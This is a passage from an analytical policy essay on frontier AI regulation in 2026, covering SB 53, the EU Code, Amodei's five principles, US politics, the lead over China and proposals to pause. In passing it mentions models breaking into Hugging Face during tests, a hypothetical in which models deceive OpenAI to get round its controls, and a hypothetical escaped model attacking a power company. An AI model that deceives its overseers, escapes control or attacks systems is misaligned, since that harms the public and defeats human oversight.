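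The reporting duties also have gaps. Most incidents that SB 53 covers involve death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody. California could have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. The EU Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and gives companies five days to report them. But some of the EU's wording was written for finished AI systems and fits the underlying models badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators should read the rules in light of their purpose, as the Code itself provides.

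OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to fit SB 53 and the EU Code, shows how law changes a company's policy. It covers the four risks that the EU Code requires companies to consider: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had earlier dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and by including manipulation, the EU's list brought much of that danger back into an OpenAI policy.

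OpenAI now has two documents. It says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while the newer document applies the framework's relevant parts to specific legal duties. This division is sensible, but it could leave the most ambitious promises outside the text that a state can most easily enforce. Regulators could avoid this by asking each developer to list every document that forms part of its legal framework.

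### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic supported SB 53, but Amodei wrote in June that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips were "not enough". In November Amodei proposed that a federal law should have at least five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. A developer would assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. It would publicly disclose serious incidents and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.
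2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, perhaps in the form of a waiting period, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
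5. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would change the most. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own rules, but cannot stop a dangerous model if the company has followed them. Amodei would give the government that power and extend it to training, so it could have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He also wants a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland expects contested judgments anyway, but would still rather have the government make them than companies weighing the risks of their own products.

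The fifth principle is the least developed. Regulators can check whether an evaluator has a desk and a login, but they have no agreed unit for measuring the rate of AI progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a legal limit of, say, 1.5 would have led to disputes. A law would need to regulate something easier to count, such as computing power or the number of days a company must wait before using a model in research.

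Amodei also wants any federal law to be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Whether Congress should override, or "preempt", state AI laws has been in dispute since 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on frontier safety, but would accept federal preemption on more ordinary matters such as deepfakes and labelling. The distinction makes sense, because fifty different state labelling rules would be a nuisance, while a second state's safety law adds protection if the first state's law is weak.

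### The White House and the next Congress

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, making a more specific objection than "regulatory capture": the proposals impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb", and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He would be right about a badly drafted law. A hospital that adapts a small model to summarise patient notes should not need a government test and an on-site evaluator, and thresholds like California's would exempt it.

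In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their calls were otherwise a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and adopted a short waiting period. These steps are small, but they go beyond asking for regulation.

Sacks fears that strict regulation would entrench the largest companies, while President Trump asked why industry leaders wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". These objections conflict, because regulation cannot both entrench those companies and bankrupt them. The administration has more consistently wanted American companies to stay ahead of China. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was also losing patience with AI leaders and had begun to regard them as a political liability.

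Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said that AI will be "a top priority" and that they are working on comprehensive legislation. Stanton interviewed two academics who disagree about its chances. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything that passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen that inaction hurt them in the midterms and may cooperate.

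The vote counts support Cohen's view for an ambitious bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Supporters of pacing will therefore need many Republican votes or a change of mind by the president. Requirements for risk assessments and incident reports are the most likely to pass, because the large companies already produce them for California and the EU. A power to block training is much less likely to pass, since it would be new, expensive for the companies and easy to portray as a gift to China. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further by forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal.

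### China, open weights and the demand for a full stop

Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. In a simple model, the extra time they can gain before China catches up equals the lead, however much they slow down. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and cut their speed to half, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months. In that time the Americans make progress that would have taken nine months at full speed, so they gain nine months. If they slow down only to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts three years, but they still gain nine months.

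Estimates of the lead vary. Amodei puts it at up to six to twelve months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The American companies also have stronger models they have not released, so the gap between the best models on each side is probably larger than in these comparisons.

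Of these figures, only the very top of Amodei's own range provides the extra year or two he hopes for. He therefore combines pacing with measures to slow China down, including stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese access to data centres abroad, and better protection against theft and "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. In the example, if such measures cut Chinese progress to 80% of its present speed, American developers working at half speed would keep their lead for 30 months and gain 15 extra months. This result depends on the controls working quickly and on China not investing more in response.

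People who want a full stop think even that is too little. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he thinks a deal with China is necessary. His organisation favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate. If China refused, it favours resuming as slowly as possible without losing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85.

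If AI is close to becoming dangerous and nobody can tell when it will, Häggström is right that developers who slow down will still reach that point. Amodei would reply that today's models help researchers foresee dangers, so time gained by slowing down is worth more than the same time spent in a full pause. Leicht adds that a country that pauses may have to start again later from a worse position. I think Lifland has the stronger argument about time, because Amodei has given little reason to think that a year or two is enough. But Lifland's plan depends on China accepting a deal, and there is little evidence yet that it would.

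In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House announced plans for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the hotline would not slow AI development, and it would help only if a government knew about the incident. OpenAI took eight days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face to notice suspicious activity. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a broader global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, which Hassabis endorsed on 30 November.

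The Chinese developer Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but it was not among the 12 companies with published safety frameworks that METR counted in 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a domestic set of commitments to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. These commitments resemble the 2023 White House pledges, and neither set specifies when a company would stop.

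Anthropic's June offer required developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, so these companies would have to go much further. They may also doubt the motives of a competitor that asks them to stop. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed for a share sale days earlier. Anthropic is also ahead of Chinese developers and wants to cut off their supply of chips, so they could easily see its request to pause as an attempt to keep them behind.

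Open weights also make a deal harder because anyone who had already downloaded a Chinese company's models could keep using and adapting them even if the company agreed to stop training. A pause could limit new training runs that need huge numbers of chips, which inspectors might be able to find, but it could not remove abilities from models people already have. Governments will therefore have to use any time they gain to strengthen defences against dangers such as hacking, whatever they agree about the next model.
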